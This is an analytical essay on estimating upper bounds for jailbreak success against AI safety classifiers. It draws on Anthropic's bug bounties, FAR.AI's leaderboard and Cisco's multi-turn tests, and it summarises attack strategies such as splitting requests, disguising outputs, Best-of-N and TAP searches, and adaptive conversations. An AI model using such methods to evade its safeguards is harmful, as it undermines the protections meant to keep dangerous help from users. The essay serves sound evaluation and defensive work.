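The filter in this test was a prototype that Sharma and colleagues had set up to be as robust as possible. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to release.

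The number of hours is an estimate. Sharma and colleagues counted the periods in which each participant used the system and calibrated the total against a survey. This gave a mean of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, though they warn that self-reported hours may have made the estimate too high. The published figure of "over 3,000" is therefore cautious, which is appropriate for calculating an upper bound on residual risk.

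### The automated test and the public challenge

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the work, also reports that a different, newer version of the filter cut attack success from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues built this version on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and trained it to block only chemical-weapons content. On a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant.

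For this test Anthropic generated 10,000 attack prompts by combining known techniques, and discarded those that failed even on an unguarded model. The published results cover 5,681 held-out prompts, made with techniques that Anthropic had not used to expand the training data. These prompts are far from independent, since they all pursue the same ten questions with recombined techniques. If they were independent, a success rate of 4.4% would have an upper confidence bound just under 5%. Sharma and colleagues also chose the blocking thresholds to maximise detection on their jailbreak dataset, so tuning may account for part of the improvement. The prompts were also fixed in advance, whereas the bounty participants could adapt to the filter.

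Anthropic then opened a version of the system focused on chemical weapons to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to clear eight levels, each with one forbidden question. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The announcement doesn't give a refusal rate for this version, although it covers the same subject as the one in the automated test.

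Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two, and they shared $55,000. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close but had needed to feed the model parts of an answer. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

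The conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. They got immediate automated feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real novice could learn only by trying to follow the answer. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in deployment it could have patched weaknesses as they appeared.

### From zero jailbreaks to a rate per hour

Suppose that red-teamers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that one discovery makes another neither more nor less likely. The number they find in T hours then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that they find none is e^(−λT). The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

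e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T

By the rule of three, applied to hours instead of prompts, zero universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours gives an upper bound of one per 1,000 hours. If real attackers worked for 100,000 hours, they could find about 100 universal jailbreaks at that maximum rate.

If the red-teamers find one, the bound is the rate at which the chance of zero or one is 5%:

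e^(−λT) × (1 + λT) = 0.05, which gives λ = 4.74/T

Reporting one discovery instead of zero thus raises the bound by 58%. The zero reported for the bug bounty depended on two decisions about what to count.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) through after the output filter had flagged the answer. They excluded the report because the classifier had worked. That's reasonable for measuring the classifier, but an attacker would still have benefited from the error. A bound on the risk from the whole system should include the report unless the developer can show that the released software has no similar faults.

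The other decision was to require answers to all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six at the half-detail standard, and Anthropic's later work defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on a majority of questions. Sharma and colleagues argue that the most successful reports mostly exploited the judge, by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to match many of the expected details. If so, nine is too high a count of universal jailbreaks, but it still shows how much the bound depends on the definition.

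| Test and what counts as an event | Events | Hours | 95% upper bound | Events allowed in 100,000 attacker hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, all ten questions | 0 | 3,000 | one per 1,000 hours | 100 |
| Bug bounty, including the software error | 1 | 3,000 | one per 630 hours | 158 |
| Bug bounty, more than six questions | 9 | 3,000 | one per 190 hours | 524 |
| Public challenge, universal jailbreak | 1 | 3,700 | one per 780 hours | 128 |

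Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, says that the bug bounty produced one universal jailbreak. That jailbreak came from the public challenge, so a reader who relied on the summary would put the wrong number into the formula for the bounty.

The last column shows the number of discoveries, each of which could lead to any number of harmful outputs. A universal jailbreak counts as one discovery whether its finder keeps it private or thousands of people copy it.

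The Poisson formula also assumes a constant success rate, which is doubtful because all four successes in the public challenge came in its last two days. If participants had spread their effort evenly over the seven days and succeeded at a constant rate, the chance of that would have been (2/7)^4, or 0.7%. Effort may have risen after Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, but participants would have had to do 47% of their work in the last two days to raise that chance to 5%. More likely, they learned as they went and needed time to work through the eight levels. If so, an attacker's fortieth hour is more likely to succeed than the first, and 3,000 hours from many briefly interested people are weaker evidence of the filter's robustness than the same number from a few persistent ones.

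Kaur's advice to treat an adaptive campaign as a single trial avoids the need to assume a constant rate. If each of the 183 active participants ran one independent campaign and none succeeded, the upper bound on the chance that a similar participant succeeds is 1.6%. A thousand attackers of the same ability and persistence could then find up to about 16 universal jailbreaks. The bound applies only to people who spend about as much time as the participants did, roughly 16 hours each based on the estimate of 3,000 hours in total.

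### The successor and its rate per query

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing had exposed two weaknesses in the original. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately, and they could get the generator to disguise its answer so that a filter checking only the output wouldn't recognise it.

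Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. An attacker who bypasses the classifiers may therefore still get a bad answer. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find variants that reduce the model's accuracy less.

The successor replaces the input and output filters with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. Since this increased the compute needed for filtering by about 50%, Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter first stage that checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the generator's internal activations. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage,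 and the system refused 0.05% of requests.

Red-teamers attacked four designs, trying to get answers to eight target questions in each campaign. Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. They divided the count by the number of queries because the designs had received different amounts of testing. The upper bounds use the same Poisson method.

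| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% upper bound per thousand | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.030 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.028 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.018 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.024 | 0.050% |

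The rates are per thousand queries, so a rate of 0.00505 is one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, or about 0.0005%. The upper bound is 4.74/198,000, or about one in 42,000, which is about 24 high-risk vulnerabilities per million queries.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final version as the most robust of the four. It has the lowest observed vulnerability rate, but the upper bound on its rate is higher than that of the two-stage design, which received almost three times as many queries. The evidence that the final version improves on the previous generation is also weak. If the two had the same true rate, there would still be about a 15% chance of the final version having at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities. Pooling the three newer designs gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation, and chance alone would produce a gap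 at least that large in the same direction about 4% of the time. The results are therefore moderate evidence that exchange classifiers are an improvement, but they aren't enough to rank the newer designs.

The campaigns differed in more than the filter. The previous generation guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the two-stage design guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. From the two-stage test onwards, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions and their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The other changes probably made the later campaigns harder tests, in which case the improvement is larger than the table shows.

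A universal jailbreak had to answer all eight questions. Red-teamers found four against the previous generation, one against the exchange classifier, and none in an estimated 1,736 hours against the final version. Rounding to 1,700 hours gives an upper bound of one per 570 hours, or about 176 universal jailbreaks per 100,000 attacker hours. The prototype's bound is lower, at 100, only because its test was longer. To match it, the final version would need another 1,300 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak.

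Discovery times also cast doubt on a constant rate. The four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation took an average of 27 self-reported hours each, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. A typical participant in the original bug bounty had probably stopped well before then.

### Who counts as a red-teamer

Cunningham and colleagues calculated the rate per query using only queries from users whose queries the classifier refused more than 5% of the time. Free access to Claude attracts people who have no interest in attacking it, and including their queries would have increased the denominator and made the filter look better than it is.

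If users below the cut-off had sent another 100,000 genuine attack queries, including them would lower the final version's rate from 0.0051 to 0.0034 per thousand and its upper bound from 0.024 to 0.016. If a stricter cut-off of 10% left only half of the 198,000 queries, the rate and the bound would double.

The rule also depends on the filter under test. A filter that blocks more requests pushes more users over the 5% threshold, which adds their queries to the denominator and lowers the filter's measured rate. With the bug-bounty prototype, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic, almost every user would have qualified. Careful attackers who rarely trigger the filter may fall below the threshold, so their queries drop out of the total. An evaluator could avoid both problems by fixing the list of red-teamers in advance or by reporting the rate under several thresholds.

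Anthropic used a different rule in the public challenge, counting only users who had passed at least one question as participants. A total of 13,960 people tried the system, sending more than 800,000 chats over more than 10,000 hours. Including everyone's hours lowers the upper bound on universal jailbreaks from one per 780 hours to one per 2,100. The narrower count is better for predicting what capable attackers will do, but it selects people partly by their success. The wider count is suited to predicting what curious members of the public will do, most of whom give up quickly.

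### What ended the bounds

The public challenge was consistent with the bound from the bug bounty. At one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, 3,700 hours would produce 3.7 on average, and the public found one. But the larger crowd's success undermined the impression that a filter with no known universal jailbreak probably has none.

A red team whose members are as skilled on average as the attackers can still be too small, because the best attacker in a large group is likely to be better than the best in a small one. Suppose that one person in 13,960 can find a universal jailbreak, as in the full count for the challenge. A group of 183 drawn at random from a large population with that share would have a 1.3% chance of including such a person. With the narrower count of one in 339, the chance would be 42%. The bounty participants were screened for experience, so the higher figure is probably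 closer, but even then a group of 183 would miss the jailbreak more often than not.

Later testing of the previous-generation design supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues don't report its total hours, but if those red-teamers sent queries at the final campaign's pace of about 114 an hour, their 695,000 queries took roughly 6,100 hours. They found four universal jailbreaks, or about one per 1,500 hours, which is below the old bound of one per 1,000.

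A bound stops applying more abruptly when the filter changes, because the hours of testing were spent on the old version. A result from a prototype that refused 44% of traffic can't be assumed to hold for a filter that refuses less than 1%. In its May 2025 report on safeguards, Anthropic relied partly on red-teaming of earlier versions of its classifiers and added tests of the versions it was preparing to release. Evidence from an earlier version is still useful for judging the method, but a statistical bound requires attack attempts against the version in use.

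Replaying old attacks against the new filter is an easy check. Sharma and colleagues did this with a random tenth of the queries from the bug bounty. About 14% succeeded against Claude with only its own safety training, and 0.5% succeeded with the prototype's two filters in place. An improved version had a lower success rate than the prototype while refusing only about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. But the bounty participants had designed those queries to beat the prototype, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not represent attacks aimed at the improved version.

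New search methods can invalidate a bound even if the filter stays the same. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage design without finding a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 190,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

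These discoveries are consistent with the arithmetic, because the bounty measured only how often its participants succeeded with the methods they used. A program that works differently has its own success rate, which only a test with that program can estimate. A bound per hour is especially fragile because a program may send as many queries in a minute as a person sends in an hour, so "100,000 attacker hours" no longer describes a fixed amount of searching. A bound per query accounts for faster attacks, but not for methods that get more information from each query. Developers who publish either kind of bound should state the search methods it was based on and withdraw it when someone demonstrates a better method.

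### Results for cybersecurity filters in 2026

Anthropic has since used the same two-stage approach to block help with cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a public bug bounty run with the security company Gray Swan. Participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to around 1,000 hours, without finding a universal jailbreak. That puts the upper bound at one universal jailbreak per 330 attacker hours. Participants also found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, so the upper bound for that kind is about one per 16,000 attempts.

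Anthropic lists several reasons for caution. Participants couldn't connect their own programs directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. They also attacked Claude Opus 4.8, with filters similar to Fable 5's, because access to Fable 5 was limited to a private competition. That competition had received 2,000 submissions, none successful, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at 0.15% per submission if the submissions were independent.

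Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute made faster progress, getting Fable 5 to answer single cyberattack questions within a few hours. After about two more days, their method sometimes worked for several steps of a longer attack, though they couldn't yet complete long tasks reliably. The institute calls these findings interim and says the time taken doesn't measure how robust the filter is compared with others. Even so, a bound based on 1,000 hours of bounty work would poorly predict what this team could do in the same time.

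Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could rewind conversations and split tasks into smaller parts. It completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with that model's usual filters. Anthropic doesn't regard the 5% as a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. The 5% figure isn't directly comparable with two successes in 100,000 bounty attempts, because each automated run could include up to 400 turns of conversation.

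Trajectory Labs, an outside company, found a strategy that got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability despite its filters. The company had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the filters and took five days to adapt it to the launch version. Changing a filter can delay an attacker without removing the weakness, and it can also introduce new ones. Anthropic now says it expects its cyber classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

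In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and fewer wrongly blocked requests than Fable 5 had at launch. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reported no evidence of critical-severity jailbreaks and described that model's cyber filters as about as robust as Fable 5.1's. Anthropic had temporarily set these filters to block more borderline requests while it worked on reducing false alarms. Calculating an upper bound from "no evidence" would require knowing how many hours or attempts the testing involved and how critical severity was defined, since that definition may differ from the earlier one for a universal jailbreak.

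## FAR.AI's leaderboard and the cost of a first jailbreak

Developers test their own models with their own attackers and definitions of success, so readers can't compare one company's report of no successful attacks with another's. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran the same set of attacks on several companies' models and published how many succeeded. It also estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a first working jailbreak. For the models that resisted every attack, the counts support an upper bound on the attack success rate, but readers can easily infer too much from the cost estimates.

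### One set of attacks for every model

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built their attacks from 67 interchangeable parts, most adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The parts combine into more than 100 million valid attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from parts that tend to work. FAR.AI sent the attacks through the companies' APIs, the interfaces that let other programs use a model, so the test covered the generator's own refusals and any filters around it.

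Each attack is a wrapper that can carry any harmful request. FAR.AI used 72 requests from each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks). It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of a domain's requests, which in practice meant at least 54 of the 72. To save money, FAR.AI tried an attack on all 72 only if the attack had already succeeded on at least 4 of 8 requests in that domain and then on at least 12 of another 24.

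| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost, random attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | none found |

The totals combine random attacks with an expert's attacks, which had very different success rates. Among random attacks, 6.3% were universal against Grok 4.5 (95% interval 5.0% to 8.0%) and 1.8% were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.1% to 2.8%). For the expert's attacks, the rates were 77% and 46%. Timm and colleagues say the expert found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks, but the expert had half as many attempts, so the expert's success rate per attack was 12 times higher against Grok and 26 times higher against Gemini.

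FAR.AI uses the same attacks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI stresses in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the standard is a minimum and that meeting it doesn't certify a model as secure.

The ranking also leaves out harmless requests that a system blocks. Timm and colleagues sent each harmful request ten times without any attack, and Fable 5's system rejected all of them before the generator produced an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's system rejected 81% of the technical biological requests before generation but only 3% of the technical chemical ones, and left the rest to the generator. Both models score zero on the leaderboard, but Fable 5 seems to depend far more on its filters. Without a false-alarm rate,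 readers can't tell how often those filters block harmless requests from ordinary users.

### Counting attacks instead of prompts

To calculate a bound, an evaluator first has to decide what counts as one trial. FAR.AI's design called for 60,000 prompts per model in the first stage alone (1,500 attacks with 40 requests each). The zero on the leaderboard counts universal jailbreaks, not harmful answers, so an evaluator can't put 60,000 into the rule of three and claim an upper bound of 0.005%. An attack that got harmful answers to three of the eight chemical requests would have dropped out in the first stage without being counted, so a model with no universal jailbreaks may still have given harmful answers.

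Each trial is one attack against one model, and an attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it proved universal in at least one domain. Fable 5 had no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks, so the formula for a clean test gives an upper bound of 0.30% on their rate. The same bound applies to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the 1,000 attacks share parts, but the program drew each combination separately, so they're still close to independent. However, the first stage tested every attack on the same eight requests per domain. If a model happened to guard against those eight unusually well, that stage would have eliminated good attacks together.

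The bound covers only attacks drawn at random from these parts. In a space of 100 million combinations, 0.30% still allows up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The bound also covers only the versions that FAR.AI tested in July. Newer versions have since appeared, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which UA.News names in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

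It would be a mistake to add the expert's 500 attacks to the random ones and report zero successes in 1,500, with an upper bound of 0.20%. One person chose all 500, so they aren't a random sample of what experts would try. Their failure is still probably stronger evidence of robustness than the failure of the random attacks, because the same 500 succeeded much more often than random ones against the two weaker models.

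### Pricing the first jailbreak

The $58 and $278 in the table are averages, calculated by dividing the money FAR.AI spent on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to check that it's reliable before depending on it, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of a first jailbreak.

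They imagine an attacker who works through the attacks in random order. The attacker tries each one on 8 requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. Any survivor goes on to a longer test of 103 requests, including the first 8, and the attacker stops when one reaches 75%. The estimate is

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

If one candidate in ten passes the short test, the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate on average. If one in a hundred passes both tests, the attacker needs to try a hundred candidates on average to find one that does.

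The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful attacks share most of their parts. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do. That makes sense for a developer who could fix all ten at once, or for an attacker assembling a new pool. It makes less sense for the attacker in the formula, who draws at random from a fixed pool and will find a first success just as quickly whether the ten successful attacks are near-duplicates or unrelated.

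For cyberattacks against Grok 4.5, the average cost was $24. The estimated cost of a first jailbreak is $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the short test and runs every candidate on 103 requests. These figures differ by up to a factor of forty for the same model, so a quoted price means little without the method used to calculate it. The ranking of models depends less on the method. When Timm and colleagues varied the length of the short test from 0 to 30 requests, along with the other settings, Grok stayed the cheapest model to break, followed by Gemini.

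The estimated cost of a first jailbreak ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. The announcement's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain" is therefore wrong. Each jailbreak counted was universal in at least one domain, but none was universal in all five.

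### What "above $14,200" means

When FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, it reported the cost of finding one as above $14,200. With zero successes, the cost formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues put in about three successes, following the rule of three. For a pool of 1,000 attacks, this gives the average cost of the search if one attack in 333 works.

Timm and colleagues interpret the result as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, assuming a jailbreak exists. But $14,200 is a lower bound on average spending, not on what each attacker would spend. If one attack in 333 works, about 63% of attackers would find a jailbreak for less than the average cost, and one in 20 would spend less than about $730.

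The floor depends on how much the tester searched. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random attacks without success, the floor would have risen to about $142,000, even though the models were the same.

The leaderboard gives the same $14,200 for every combination of model and domain without a universal jailbreak, whether or not the attacker runs the short test. Yet the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. The short test should also make a difference, because if almost every attack fails it, the attempts per candidate should fall from 103 to about 8. If $14,200 is right for an attacker who skips the test, the lower bound for one who uses it should be nearer $1,100. The published formula doesn't explain why the figures are the same, so $14,200 is best read as a common reporting limit.

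FAR.AI's claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" compares Grok's average cost of $58 with this floor. If both figures are first-jailbreak costs, the gap is 69-fold to 139-fold, depending on the domain. A comparison based only on the counts is easier to defend, and it shows that the success rate of random attacks against Grok was at least 21 times the upper bound for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI adds that all the prices are for an attacker who already has its tools.

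### When the judge is wrong

All these counts depend on an automated judge. FAR.AI had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, score each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it included. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three. FAR.AI's red-teamers then labelled 600 answers by hand and reviewed the 84 on which they had disagreed with the judge a second time, blind.

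| Domain | False-positive rate (95% interval) | False-negative rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3% (1.1% to 4.4%) | 23.6% (18.7% to 29.3%) |
| Biological | 0% (0% to 16.1%) | 33.3% (22.7% to 45.9%) |
| Chemical | 7.6% (3.3% to 16.5%) | 19.0% (10.0% to 33.3%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% (0.6% to 7.7%) | 22.9% (13.3% to 36.5%) |
| Explosives | 1.2% (0.2% to 6.4%) | 26.9% (16.8% to 40.3%) |
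| Cyber | 0% (0% to 4.0%) | 11.4% (5.0% to 24.0%) |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the judge flagged, and the false-negative rate is the share of real jailbreaks that it missed. The judge missed nearly a quarter of the jailbreaks in the sample, so the published counts are more likely too low than too high.

The miss rate could be much higher in the full test than in the sample. All the confirmed jailbreaks came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for those two models Timm and colleagues deliberately drew about half the sample from answers the judge had flagged. Among the 206 answers the judge had cleared, people found 58 jailbreaks, or 28%. If the judge clears 80% of answers in the full test, the share of jailbreaks it misses rises to about 54%.

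Nobody can estimate the judge's miss rate for the models with clean results. The sample included 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the final labels contained no jailbreaks among them, so the judge had none to miss. The sample included no answers from Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5. To measure the miss rate on such a model, FAR.AI would need harmful answers written in its style, for example from a copy of the model with its safeguards removed.

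If an evaluator does know the error rates, correcting for them takes one equation. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of failures that it correctly clears. If the true success rate is p, the judge flags real successes and false alarms in these proportions:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

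p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

FAR.AI's overall figures give the judge a sensitivity of 0.764 and a specificity of 0.977. If the judge flagged 30% of answers, the corrected rate would be 0.277/0.741, or about 37%.

With zero detections, the formula gives a negative rate unless specificity is exactly 1. An evaluator who needs an upper bound can avoid this by ignoring false alarms, because these can only add to the observed rate. The observed rate is therefore at least p × sensitivity, and dividing its upper bound by sensitivity gives an upper bound on p. With no detections in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the observed rate is 0.30%. The bound on p is then 0.30%/0.75, or 0.40%, at a sensitivity of 75%, and 0.65% at a sensitivity of 46% (a 54% miss rate).

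These bounds are illustrative and don't apply to Fable 5, because FAR.AI measured the judge's errors per answer, while a trial here is a whole attack. Errors on single answers can have a much larger effect on whether an attack counts as universal. If the judge's misses were spread evenly, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% for the judge to flag 75% of its answers on average. If an attack worked on 90% of requests, the judge would have about a one in six chance of flagging at least 54 of the 72 answers.

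In biology the judge missed a third of the jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, even a perfect attack would average 48 flagged answers out of 72 and would usually miss the threshold. That might partly explain why neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology. Their systems also rejected over 80% of plain biological requests before the generator answered, which may be the whole explanation. The misses probably aren't evenly spread, since 385 of the expert's 500 attacks passed the threshold against Grok. Strong attacks may get full, explicit answers that the judge rarely overlooks. FAR.AI could settle the question by having people label every answer to a few dozen attacks that narrowly failed.

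### Attackers who respond to refusals

FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance. Some included a scripted follow-up message, but none adapted to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, though they note that such methods work better against well-defended models, where the results of fixed attacks tend to stop improving.

In May 2026, the networking company Cisco compared fixed prompts with conversations on 15 models (Conley and Chang, 2026, *Proprietary Problems*). It tested each model with 2,006 single prompts, and also ran 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. These tests ran without a product's content filters, so they measure the generators alone.

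| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

In an earlier study of eight models with openly available weights, Cisco had found attack success rates 2 to 10 times higher in conversations than with single prompts. For the Amazon models, the rates were lower in conversations. Extra turns can't make the best available attack less successful, because an attacker can always open with the single prompt and continue only if it fails. The fall must therefore come from differences between the two sets of attacks. Cisco had chosen its single prompts partly because they succeed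 often, and the conversations followed other strategies. This difference may also explain part of Gemini 3 Pro's rise of 55 percentage points. Conley and Chang present their results as comparisons and don't claim that the extra turns caused the change.

The conversation results are also less precise than the sample size suggests. Conley and Chang count individual attacks, but the 6,986 attacks come from only 1,456 conversations, or roughly 466 attacks in 97 conversations per model. If attacks were independent, Claude Opus 4.5's 11.16% would have a margin of error of about 2.9 percentage points. If attacks within a conversation had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be about 4.9 points. The rise for Gemini 3 Pro is far too large for this to matter, but seven of the eight lowest rates are between 11% and 17%, and the order of those models could easily be due to chance. Conley and Chang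 also didn't recheck the success labels.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) makes recommendations that deal with the same weakness. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how much a model's response raises or lowers the likelihood of harm, and how severe that harm would be. Anthropic argues, in a passage Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, that people often extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may have failed by the fifth. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user presents a romance scam step by step as help for a widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner, and each question could pass as innocent.

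Anthropic has a second model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, according to Business Standard. A conversation counts as a failure if any answer in it is inappropriate, so the failure rate depends on the conversation's length. A model with a 5% chance of failing at each turn, independently of the others, would fail 40% of ten-turn conversations. With FAR.AI's false-positive rate of 2.3% per answer, a judge would also wrongly fail about 21% of ten-turn conversations in which every answer was harmless. Anthropic recommends checking automated judges against human experts. For long conversations, the check has to cover whole conversations as well as single answers.

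### Success as a function of budget

Single prompts and conversations are two levels of attacker effort. To measure more levels, an evaluator can record how many attempts each search needed and plot the share of requests that succeeded within one attempt, within two, and so on up to the budget. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) drew these curves for 11 published attack methods. They allowed each method at most 100 calls to the target model per request, counting each generated answer as one call, and ended each search at its first success.

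The ranking of attack methods changed with the number of calls allowed. TAP uses a language model to improve its prompts, while Best-of-N keeps trying random variations. Against a small Llama model, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of 200 requests within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, at 96.0% to 91.5%. TAP's lead at 5 calls is clear, but Best-of-N's lead at 100 calls amounts to nine requests and could be chance. A set of eight fixed templates averaged 90.7% across five models and beat most of the automated methods with far fewer calls.

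A developer can weight the curve by how long it expects attackers to persist. Suppose that 90% of them give up after 5 calls and 10% go on to 100. With Best-of-N, about 49% of them (0.9 × 43.5% + 0.1 × 96.0%) would succeed against that Llama model. With TAP, about 64% would, so TAP is the greater threat from this group even though its final score is lower.

If a search ends after 100 failed calls, the evaluator knows only that success would have taken more than 100, which statisticians call a censored observation. He and colleagues count it as exactly 100 when they average the number of calls. Against GPT-4o, Best-of-N succeeded on 109 of 200 requests, with an average of 64.2 calls. The 91 failures account for 9,100 of the 12,840 calls, and the successful searches averaged only about 34. With a budget of 200 calls per request and no further successes, the overall average would have risen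 to about 110. One method never succeeded against one of the models, so its average of 100 calls is just the budget. Similarly, the $14,200 floor reflects the size of FAR.AI's search.

Dropping the failed searches would be worse, because the average would then describe only the easy requests. If more than half the searches succeed, the median number of calls is a better summary, since it doesn't depend on where the failed searches stopped. Otherwise the evaluator can report the curve up to the budget and make no claim beyond it.

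People in a bug bounty stop at different times, which makes the curve harder to estimate. Suppose that 100 people attack a filter and 10 succeed in the first ten hours. Of the other 90, 40 then leave and 50 continue, and 10 of those 50 succeed in the next ten hours. Dividing the 20 successes by all 100 people gives 20%, but this counts those who left as if they had tried for the full 20 hours and failed. Excluding them gives 20 of 60, or 33%, but this discards the ten hours they did spend. The Kaplan-Meier method, which is standard in medical trials, multiplies the probabilities that the filter holds in each period. These are 0.9 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so an attacker's chance of success within 20 hours is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. The method assumes that those who left would have done as well as those who stayed. People who leave a bug bounty have often run out of ideas, in which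 case 28% is too high for the group as a whole, though it may be about right for persistent attackers.

The evaluator also has to choose how to measure an attacker's effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts computing operations and finds that models which look robust when effort is measured in queries can fail badly when it is measured in computation. Larger models greatly increased the computation needed for optimisation attacks, which was already high, but gave little protection against templates, which need little computation. Within a single model, the computation needed differed by up to about five times between categories of harm, which an overall average would hide.

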